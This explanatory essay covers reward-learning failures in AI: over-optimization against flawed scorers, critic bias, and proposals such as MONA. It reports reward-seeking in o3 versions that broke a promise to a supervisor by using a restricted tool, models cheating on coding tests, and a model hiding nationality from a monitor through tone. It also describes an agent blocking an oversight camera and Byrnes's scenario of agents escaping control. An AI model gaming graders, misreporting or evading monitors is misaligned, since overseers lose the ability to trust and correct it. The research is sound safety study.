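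The habit could then pass to later models without any reward. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If rewarded answers mention goblins, a model trained on them learns to mention goblins, and its own answers may become the next set of examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

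OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures increased again, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex. This fits the theory that the habit persisted through reused answers, but OpenAI doesn't report testing the theory directly by training the same model with and without those answers.

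### Why this was not superstition

Skinner's pigeons got food regardless of what they did, but outputs that mentioned goblins tended to score higher than those that didn't. If creature words had not affected the reward, outputs containing them should have scored higher in only about half of the datasets. Accidental reinforcement would also have been unlikely to favor the same words in dataset after dataset.

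The model correctly learned what earned reward, but the scorer rewarded the wrong thing. More training with the same scorer would only have strengthened the habit, so OpenAI was right to change the reward. OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy scores, but it was presumably a reward model or another language model, since a simple program can't judge playfulness.

The scorer may have favored creatures themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. OpenAI's comparison can't separate these explanations, because answers with goblins probably differed from those without them in other ways too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how the second explanation could work. In a small simulation trained with GRPO, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Traits correlated with the reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.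 The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, predicted these changes closely.

OpenAI could test whether the word "goblin" itself raised the reward by changing "little goblin" to "little problem" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions. Even if the scores were equal, the habit would not be superstitious in Skinner's sense, because the word would still have appeared with higher rewards regularly, not by chance.

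How fast such a habit grows also depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for training with GRPO:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

- Δθ is the change, after one batch of answers, in the logarithm of the behavior's weight. The weight determines how likely the behavior is.
- κη is a constant that depends on the training method.
- π is the share of answers that show the behavior.
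- Ā is the average advantage of those answers, as GRPO calculates it.

Suppose κη is 1 and answers with goblins have an average advantage of 0.5. If 0.1 percent of answers mention goblins, Δθ is 0.0005. If 10 percent do, Δθ is 0.05, or 100 times as much. A small habit can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then grow quickly. If no answer mentions a goblin, Δθ is zero, no matter how high a score such an answer would have received.

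### When a higher score means a worse answer

OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. A grader that scores each answer separately can't account for how many goblins a user has already seen that day, so it may keep rewarding the joke long after people are tired of it. This is an example of over-optimization, in which training against an imperfect reward model first improves the answers and later makes them worse.

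Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices from 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's "gold" score rose and then fell.

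In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the simplifying assumption that the predicted score rises in proportion to d.

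| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Predicted score | Gold score, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The predicted score is highest when choosing from 60,000 answers, but the actual result is best at about 150. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning with PPO, they found a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

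Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Choosing high scores then selects for quality and noise equally, so average quality rises half as much as the score and never falls. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or optimization exploited systematic mistakes in the reward model, of which a preference for goblins would be an example.

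Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly did better than guessing. Gao and colleagues tried a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the actor close to its starting point, as in Dreamer 4. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Enlarging the actor from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimization noticeably worse.

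Over-optimization can also happen without a separate reward model, in methods that adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for PPO also fits these methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

More recent measurements show that extra data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score each reward model could reach.

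Their theory says that the possible improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

Here K is the KL distance the developer allows from the original model, and M is the number of comparisons. While K is below ln M, raising it can help. Beyond that point the data can't support further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √ln M by only 1.4.

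The measured peaks fit this rule well. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight-line relationship with M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the judge's choices. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not retrain the language model. Their judge was again a model, so if it had favored answers that mentioned goblins, the experiment would have counted those mentions as quality.

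### Testing for pursuit of the grader's approval

A model can say "goblin" because using that word was rewarded in the past, without representing a reward or a grader. It would be more worrying if a model worked out what its grader rewards and did that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that wants to do the task well.

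Their test changes what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in a program and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is the "grader gap":

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

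If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preference instead. The comparison needs two copies because reading about a style could make a model use it more, regardless of who prefers it. Models often recognize a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt as a test, so Højmark and colleagues did not put one there.

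They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation, with no grader involved, the gaps changed little. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever authority they read about.

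In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
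|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87 percent rate shown in the table. When it believed that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise in 91 percent of cases. A developer who saw only that behavior might think the model was honest, although its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

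The test results also matched what the researchers already knew about some models' tendencies. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests for reward. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training changed the gap much less in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which fit Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less fully.

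Reward training doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. This doesn't contradict the o3 result, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained.

### Why varied training might encourage it

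The variety of the training tasks might be one reason for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

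Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update increases the weight of every strategy that earned reward by 1 percent. With a single environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general strategy of guessing what the grader rewards both grow about 21,000-fold, so the trick keeps any lead it started with. With 100 environments, each trick helps in only 10 updates and grows by about 10 percent, while the general strategy still grows 21,000-fold and could overtake a trick that started with 10,000 times its weight.

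This example assumes that the model tries the general strategy in every update. In practice, a strategy that is rare at first has few chances to earn reward, as the formula for goblins implies. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, uses a toy model to explore how the two effects trade off. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

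Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns as much as reward-seeking unless the grader is wrong, in which case only reward-seeking earns the reward. More varied training therefore can't solve this problem the way moving the coin did in CoinRun, because the reward always follows the grader's approval.

The o3 experiments follow one training run over time, so they don't test the prediction about variety. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, using the same amount of compute for each copy, and then compare their grader gaps.

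### Is this goal-tracking on reward?

Reward-seeking resembles a rat's goal-tracking in that the model directs its behavior at the source of the reward and can drop an act when it no longer predicts a reward for it. The o3 copies changed their behavior after reading about the grader, without first being rewarded for the new behavior. A stored habit, such as saying "goblin", should not change that easily, so the results look more like planning toward an outcome.

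But the likeness depends on whose goal is meant. For the developers, the grader's approval is only a sign of good work, so a model that pursues approval at the expense of the work is closer to a sign-tracker. Another difference is that the rat eats its pellet, while a model receives nothing comparable. Reward only adjusts the model, and there may be none after training.

The grader gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but a model that seeks approval only to protect another aim has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several closely related things a model might pursue, and that some of the others are at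 least as plausible. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, says that current models often take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, but don't yet do so in a fully coherent way. "Goal-tracking on reward" is therefore a fair description of how the late version of o3 behaved in these tests, but it is too early to conclude that reward is the model's goal in general.

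## Value estimates that no outcome corrects

A value function's mistakes should be easier to correct than a fixed reward model's, because a value function learns from rewards that occur. In the example of the light before food, each meal moved the predictions closer to the truth. But a critic also learns from its own predictions about later states. If the system favors whatever those predictions rate highest, errors can grow even when every reward is accurate.

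### How noise becomes optimism

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, all worth exactly 0. Its estimates of their values are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average, so an agent that values its situation by its highest estimate will be too optimistic.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, use this kind of example to explain a fault in Q-learning. This common method learns a value for each action and moves it toward

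r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

The optimism therefore spreads backward to earlier actions. Suppose that every action leads to another situation of the same kind, the reward is always 0, γ is 0.9, and fresh noise enters at each update. If the estimates are already too high by b on average, the best-looking one is too high by b + 1.54. The next update then changes the average inflation to

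b ← 0.9(b + 1.54)

| Updates | Average inflation, b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 13.8 |

The inflation settles where b = 0.9(b + 1.54), which gives b = 1.386/0.1. The agent's value estimate therefore rises to about 13.9, even though the reward is 0 at every step. Choosing the highest estimate creates the inflation, and bootstrapping spreads it. With only one action to choose from, the errors would average out and b would stay at zero.

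van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the estimates for m equally good actions average to the true value, with a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least one third. The errors don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

Inflation can do harm because in practice it raises some estimates more than others, which can change how the agent ranks its actions. Raising every estimate equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a Q-learning agent, on Atari video games and found that its estimates were consistently higher than the rewards it went on to collect. In two games where the estimates were extremely high, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

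Double DQN is meant to reduce overestimation by choosing the action with one set of value estimates and evaluating it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's error for the chosen action averages zero. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network as the second set, so the errors are not fully independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy, and researchers are still working on the problem.

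### The same loop between actor and critic

Many actor-critic systems change the actor a little at a time instead of picking the highest value from a list, so it was unclear whether the critic would still become too optimistic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that this can happen when the actor adjusts its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.

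The proof compares two small changes to the actor. Change A follows the critic's estimates, and change B follows the true values, which the system doesn't know. Suppose the critic doesn't underestimate the result of B. Then, on average:

critic's estimate of A ≥ critic's estimate of B ≥ true value of B ≥ true value of A

The first step holds because A is the better change by the critic's estimates, and the last holds because B is actually better. The critic therefore overestimates the actor it has helped to train. This error can then reinforce itself, because the actor takes an overrated action more often and the critic's next estimates build on it.

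Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect in simulated robots that learned to hop or walk. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 situations was clearly higher than the reward the robots obtained in 1,000 runs. In another test, the researchers varied how quickly they updated the copy of the critic that supplied its targets. The critic's estimates settled at every speed tested when the actor was frozen, but fast updates made them diverge when the actor was also learning.

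Double DQN's remedy did little here because the actor changed so slowly that the old and new networks gave nearly the same estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues instead trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates. This can make the estimates too low, but those errors spread less because the actor avoids actions with low estimates.

This safeguard's benefit depended on the task. Removing it from the full method lowered a four-legged robot's average score from 4,185 to 850 and the hopping robot's from 3,305 to 1,837. A two-legged running robot did slightly better without it, averaging 9,793 instead of 9,533.

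### Learning from another agent's experience

An agent that can act has some natural protection against optimism. If it overrates an untried action, it will probably try it, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, a paper presented at a 2019 conference, tested what happens without this protection. They trained agents to control the hopping robot using only data from another agent, in three ways:

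- **Varied data.** The first agent acted with a lot of added randomness for a million steps, and the second then learned from the whole record.
- **Shared data.** Both agents learned at the same time, by the same method and from the same growing record, but only the first one acted.
- **Expert data.** A fully trained agent supplied a million steps of skilled behavior.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The shared-data experiment is the most revealing because the gap was large in every trial, even though the two agents differed only in their starting networks and in which of them acted. With expert data, the second agent soon began to favor actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

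Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error. The critic may greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. The actor then becomes more likely to choose those actions, and the critic uses their inflated values to update its estimates for earlier steps.

The remedy was to keep the actor close to actions that appear in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an actor restricted this way does at least as well as the agent that supplied the data, in a simplified setting where the number of situations is limited and the effects of actions are not random. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the agent that had collected the data. A version of the restricted method did better than those existing methods.

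Developers still face this problem, but they now plan for it. A penalty kept Dreamer 4 close to the recorded players' behavior, and OVOGO does not learn long-term values from new actions. Both measures are meant to guard against value estimates that no outcome would correct.

### When a wrong critic does no harm

A critic can also be completely wrong without misleading the actor on average. This happens when it serves only as a baseline, a standard of comparison for rewards the agent really obtained. Let G be the total reward that follows an action a in state s. The actor's update is then

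(G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the actor chooses a, and ∇ stands for the change in the actor's settings that would raise a quantity fastest. To find the critic's effect on the average update, take the part that contains V(s) and average it over the actions:

Σ π(a|s) V(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = V(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)

= V(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0

The first line uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The derivation doesn't require V(s) to be accurate.

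Suppose an actor chooses A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and a single setting controls the balance. A brings a reward of 1 and B brings 0. A positive update makes A more likely:

| Critic's value, V(s) | Update after choosing A | Update after choosing B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | +0.04 | +0.64 | +0.16 |
| 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 100 | −19.8 | +80 | +0.16 |

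The absurd value of 100 doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates vary so much that the actor would need far more experience to learn anything.

Bootstrapping removes this protection because it replaces G with r + γV(s′). The next state s′ depends on the action, so an error in V(s′) can favor one action over another and no longer cancels. Suppose the reward in the example comes later, γ is 1, and A leads to a state worth 1 while B leads to a state worth 0. If the critic wrongly values B's state at 3, the average update is 0.16 × (1 − 3) = −0.32, and the actor learns to choose B, whatever V(s) is.

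*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the setting λ that PPO uses to mix the two kinds of update. When λ is 1, the actor learns from actual returns and the critic is only a baseline. Lowering λ makes the updates less noisy but lets an inaccurate critic bias them. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem because more data reduces noise, while bias can leave the actor with a poor solution however much data it gets.

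The guarantee applies to the average update from new attempts by the current actor. PPO reuses each batch and limits the size of its changes, so the guarantee holds only approximately for PPO. It also protects the actor only from the critic's errors. If the reward is wrong, as it was with the goblins, the actor learns the mistake from actual returns.

### Critics in long reasoning

Bootstrapping's weakness shows in language models that reason at length, because thousands of tokens may separate an early step from the reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so it did not favor short responses. Yet soon after PPO training began, the model's responses became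 much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to the critic. Following common practice, they had initialized it as a copy of a reward model. That model had learned to score only finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer went on, so almost every token seemed to be an improvement.

If the estimate rises by 0.001 with each token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gets a total advantage of about 0.02 before the final reward is counted, while one with ten steps left gets about 0.008. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias toward early tokens made the model write shorter responses.

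The real reward could hardly correct the critic's early estimates. With λ at 0.95, the reward's weight 500 tokens before the end is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one part in 100 billion. *VAPO* (2025) describes the critic's updates in long answers as "almost entirely bootstrapped" from biased estimates.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before training the actor, they trained the critic on the actual results of answers from a fixed model. During the main training, they kept λ at 1 for the critic, so that it always learned from actual results, but let the actor use a lower value. They tested the methods on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

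| Method | Average accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO, with no critic | 35.8% |
| Improved critic, λ = 0.9 for the actor | 34.3% |
| Improved critic, λ = 0.95 for the actor | 41.3% |
| Improved critic, λ = 0.99 for the actor | 41.9% |
| Improved critic, λ = 1 for the actor | 29.4% |

The baseline result fully guarantees that the version in the last row is unbiased, yet it did worse than the other versions with the improved critic. Once the critic was reasonably accurate, the extra noise hurt more than the lack of bias helped.

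Yuan and colleagues also argue that the actor can use any value function without adding bias, but their derivation shows this only for the V(s) that serves as a baseline. Value estimates for later states remain in the update whenever λ is below 1, and they can bias it. The actor was at less risk of this in these runs because actual results had made the critic more accurate.

In this failure, the critic started with the wrong values and the reward came too late to correct them. Overestimation in Q-learning instead comes from choosing the highest estimate.

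Later work has improved critics but has not fully solved the problem. *CVPO* (2026) reports that a 2025 method that also adjusts λ to the length of the answer outperformed GRPO on various mathematical tasks. Another method trained the actor on actual returns alone, which led to larger fluctuations. *CVPO* still finds "notable deficiencies in feedback precision" in methods that use critics. This fits the earlier finding that PPO critics track value poorly within a single answer.

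### The case for learning from outcomes

If critics go wrong when outcomes don't correct them, an obvious remedy is to train AI systems on more outcomes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn over months or years from what their actions do in the world, and not mainly from human judgments made in advance.

The best argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that a judge who hasn't seen an idea's result can't reward merit they don't recognize. An expert can guess whether a cake recipe is good, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. The eater's report is human feedback, but it still counts as experience because it follows the outcome. The paper cites AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Without testing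 ideas against outcomes, the paper argues, an agent would inherit the mistaken assumptions in human writing and have no way to overturn them.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to user feedback rather than a single fixed measure of success. For a user who wants to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's reported satisfaction could adjust the combination over time. If an agent pursued the wrong thing, users would complain, and their complaints would change its reward before it did great harm. Silver and Sutton concede that this can't guarantee that the agent's goals will match people's, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

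Their plan would still use predicted feedback. An agent with a five-year goal can't wait five years to start learning, and they expect to need better value functions for long streams of experience whose results are still incomplete. Outcomes would eventually correct those estimates, but the agent would act on them in the meantime.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. He objects that the plan does not settle the hardest question, which is what to reward. A step counter measures a real outcome, but an agent could raise the count by attaching the device to a paint shaker. It could raise a user's reported satisfaction by pressuring or manipulating the user.

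Letting users adjust the mixture doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something that becomes dangerous when a capable agent pursues it far enough. Byrnes compares the range of choices to a "100-dimensional snake pit". The baseline result supports him on this point, because learning from actual returns makes an actor pursue the reward more faithfully, whether or not it is the right reward.

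Byrnes also argues that some corrections come too late. An agent that plans ahead uses its learned values to judge a plan before carrying it out, and the real reward can correct those values only afterward. By then, the agent may have copied itself beyond its developers' control or rewritten its own reward. An agent's values can also keep it away from the experience that would change them. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they expect to regret the addiction.

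For now, as Byrnes acknowledges, developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again. His argument depends on future agents that can foresee this and hide their intentions. He thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody, himself included, has one yet. Silver and Sutton's plan for gradual correction is therefore most plausible when mistakes are visible and reversible.

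### The case for an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose nearly the opposite of learning from outcomes. Their method, from Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action if it leads to high reward later, even when nobody understands why it works. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be:

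ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later reward

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer looks ahead, but the training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions. An agent therefore gets no reward for a step whose only benefit is setting up a later trick, unless the overseer approves of that step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could pass easily. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

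In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten version. By design, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

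A more accurate critic would not have prevented either trick, since both earned the reward. In a further test, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on the loan decision that a frozen model then made from it. The hidden signals returned, because wording that influenced the frozen model now earned approval. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

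These were small, artificial tasks, and two of them had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering a user or writing the expected test answers into a program. Someone must still decide what deserves approval, so MONA solves only part of Byrnes's problem.

MONA's greatest drawback is that it makes agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because no human overseer would have approved it. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such moves, and Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for the most capable AI.

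A compromise is to let the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simple grid game, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Longer horizons, which count rewards from more steps ahead, generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very noisy foresight, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

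The MONA paper suggests its method for cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and no monitor can reliably catch them. It does not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose tricks developers could usually detect and correct. Go is a poor guide to the cases MONA is meant for because its rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the measure of success may be wrong, a high score doesn't show whether a baffling action is a discovery or a trick.

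## Where the comparison with animals holds and fails

Crair's article describes the reinforcement learning behind AI systems as "far more pigeon than human." The comparison fits the learning rule better than the failures, because a pigeon can learn exactly what earns its food and still lose the food by pecking. None of the machine failures is quite like this.

### Four questions about each failure

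| Case | Was the prediction wrong? | Did reward depend on the behavior? | Did the behavior come from an earlier repertoire? | Did real outcomes keep arriving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig rooting at its coins | Probably not | Rooting delayed it | Yes, inherited | Yes |
| Pigeon pecking when a peck cancels food | No | Yes, pecking lost it | Yes, inherited | Yes |
| Rat approaching the lever | No | No | Yes, inherited | Yes |
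| Pigeon fed on a timer | Probably not | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Game agent running past the coin | Only once the coin had moved | Running right earned it in training but not in the test | No | No, learning had stopped |
| Language model rewarded at random | Nothing predicted the reward | No | Yes, from pretraining | Rewards arrived but carried no information |
| Language model mentioning goblins | The scorer misjudged quality | Yes, answers with goblins tended to score higher | Partly | No, only the scorer's judgments |
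| Agent trained on a fixed record | Yes, for actions missing from the record | Yes, but the agent never tried those actions | No | No |

The animal cases are much alike. The animals' expectation of food was about right, food kept coming, and they did something their species does anyway. The machine cases differ more from one another, and none combines all three conditions. More experience should help the game agent and the agent trained on a fixed record, and a better scorer should help the model that mentioned goblins. Neither remedy would have helped the pigeons, which already had accurate expectations and plenty of experience.

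PPO's collapse on long reasoning is a mixed case. Correct results kept arriving but barely changed the critic's early estimates, and outcomes can correct a system only if they change the predictions that govern its actions.

The question about repertoire is harder to answer for a language model than for a pig. We can watch how pigs feed, but a model's present behavior may not show which behaviors reward can bring out. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo, saved at different points in training, that each solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

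A very small repertoire of cheating can be enough for reward training to turn it into a habit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a simple coding task in which a model could earn the reward by cheating. When about 1 percent of the examples in earlier fine-tuning showed cheating, large models came to cheat nearly 100 percent of the time within a few hundred steps of reward training, while models without those examples did not. Earlier examples don't always lead to the habit, though. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating after similar preparation, while Qwen models of about the same size did not.

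### Why a standard critic would not clutch the coin

The raccoon's trouble with its coin shows why an ordinary actor-critic should avoid this kind of failure. Suppose the raccoon is standing at the box. Depositing the coin brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial, each step takes the same time, and γ is 0.9. With accurate values, holding the coin is worth 1. If the coin is on the floor, the raccoon needs one step to pick it up, so that situation is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The prediction errors are then:

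| Action | δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|
| Deposit the coin | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Pick the coin up from the floor | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Rub the coin and keep holding it | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.10 |
| Drop the coin on the floor | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

An actor trained on these errors becomes less likely to rub the coin or drop it. The coin has a high value because it leads to food, but picking it up earns no credit beyond what the critic already predicted. If the raccoon drops the coin and picks it up again, the total error is −0.19, which is the change in value from getting the food two steps later (0.9² − 1).

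The coin is more attractive early in training. Suppose the critic has learned that holding the coin is worth 1 but still gives the coin on the floor a value of 0. Picking it up then produces an error of +0.9, so the actor learns to do so. Dayan and colleagues point out that actor-critic systems learn to pursue distant goals in this way, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. But dropping the coin produces an error of −1, so dropping it and picking it up again gives −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, as before. The raccoon therefore gains nothing from the loop, even though the critic's value for the coin on the floor is wrong.

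This is an example of a general theorem. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that some extra rewards can't change which behavior is best. They have the form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ (phi), assigns a number to every state. The prediction error δ is the real reward plus F, with the critic's value function as the potential.

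Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the proof by adding up the extra rewards along a path of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As the path gets longer, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. A single step around a loop can still earn extra reward, as Bahrpeyma stresses, but looping can't increase the agent's total.

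The potential doesn't have to be accurate to leave the best behavior unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to use a model's rough judgments of progress as the potential. But a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow or direct exploration away from useful places, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026).

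By the theorem, shaping lowers the value of every action this agent can take in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. In Dayan's model of the pigeon, by contrast, predicted reward adds only to the strength of pecking, so pecking can move ahead of a better action.

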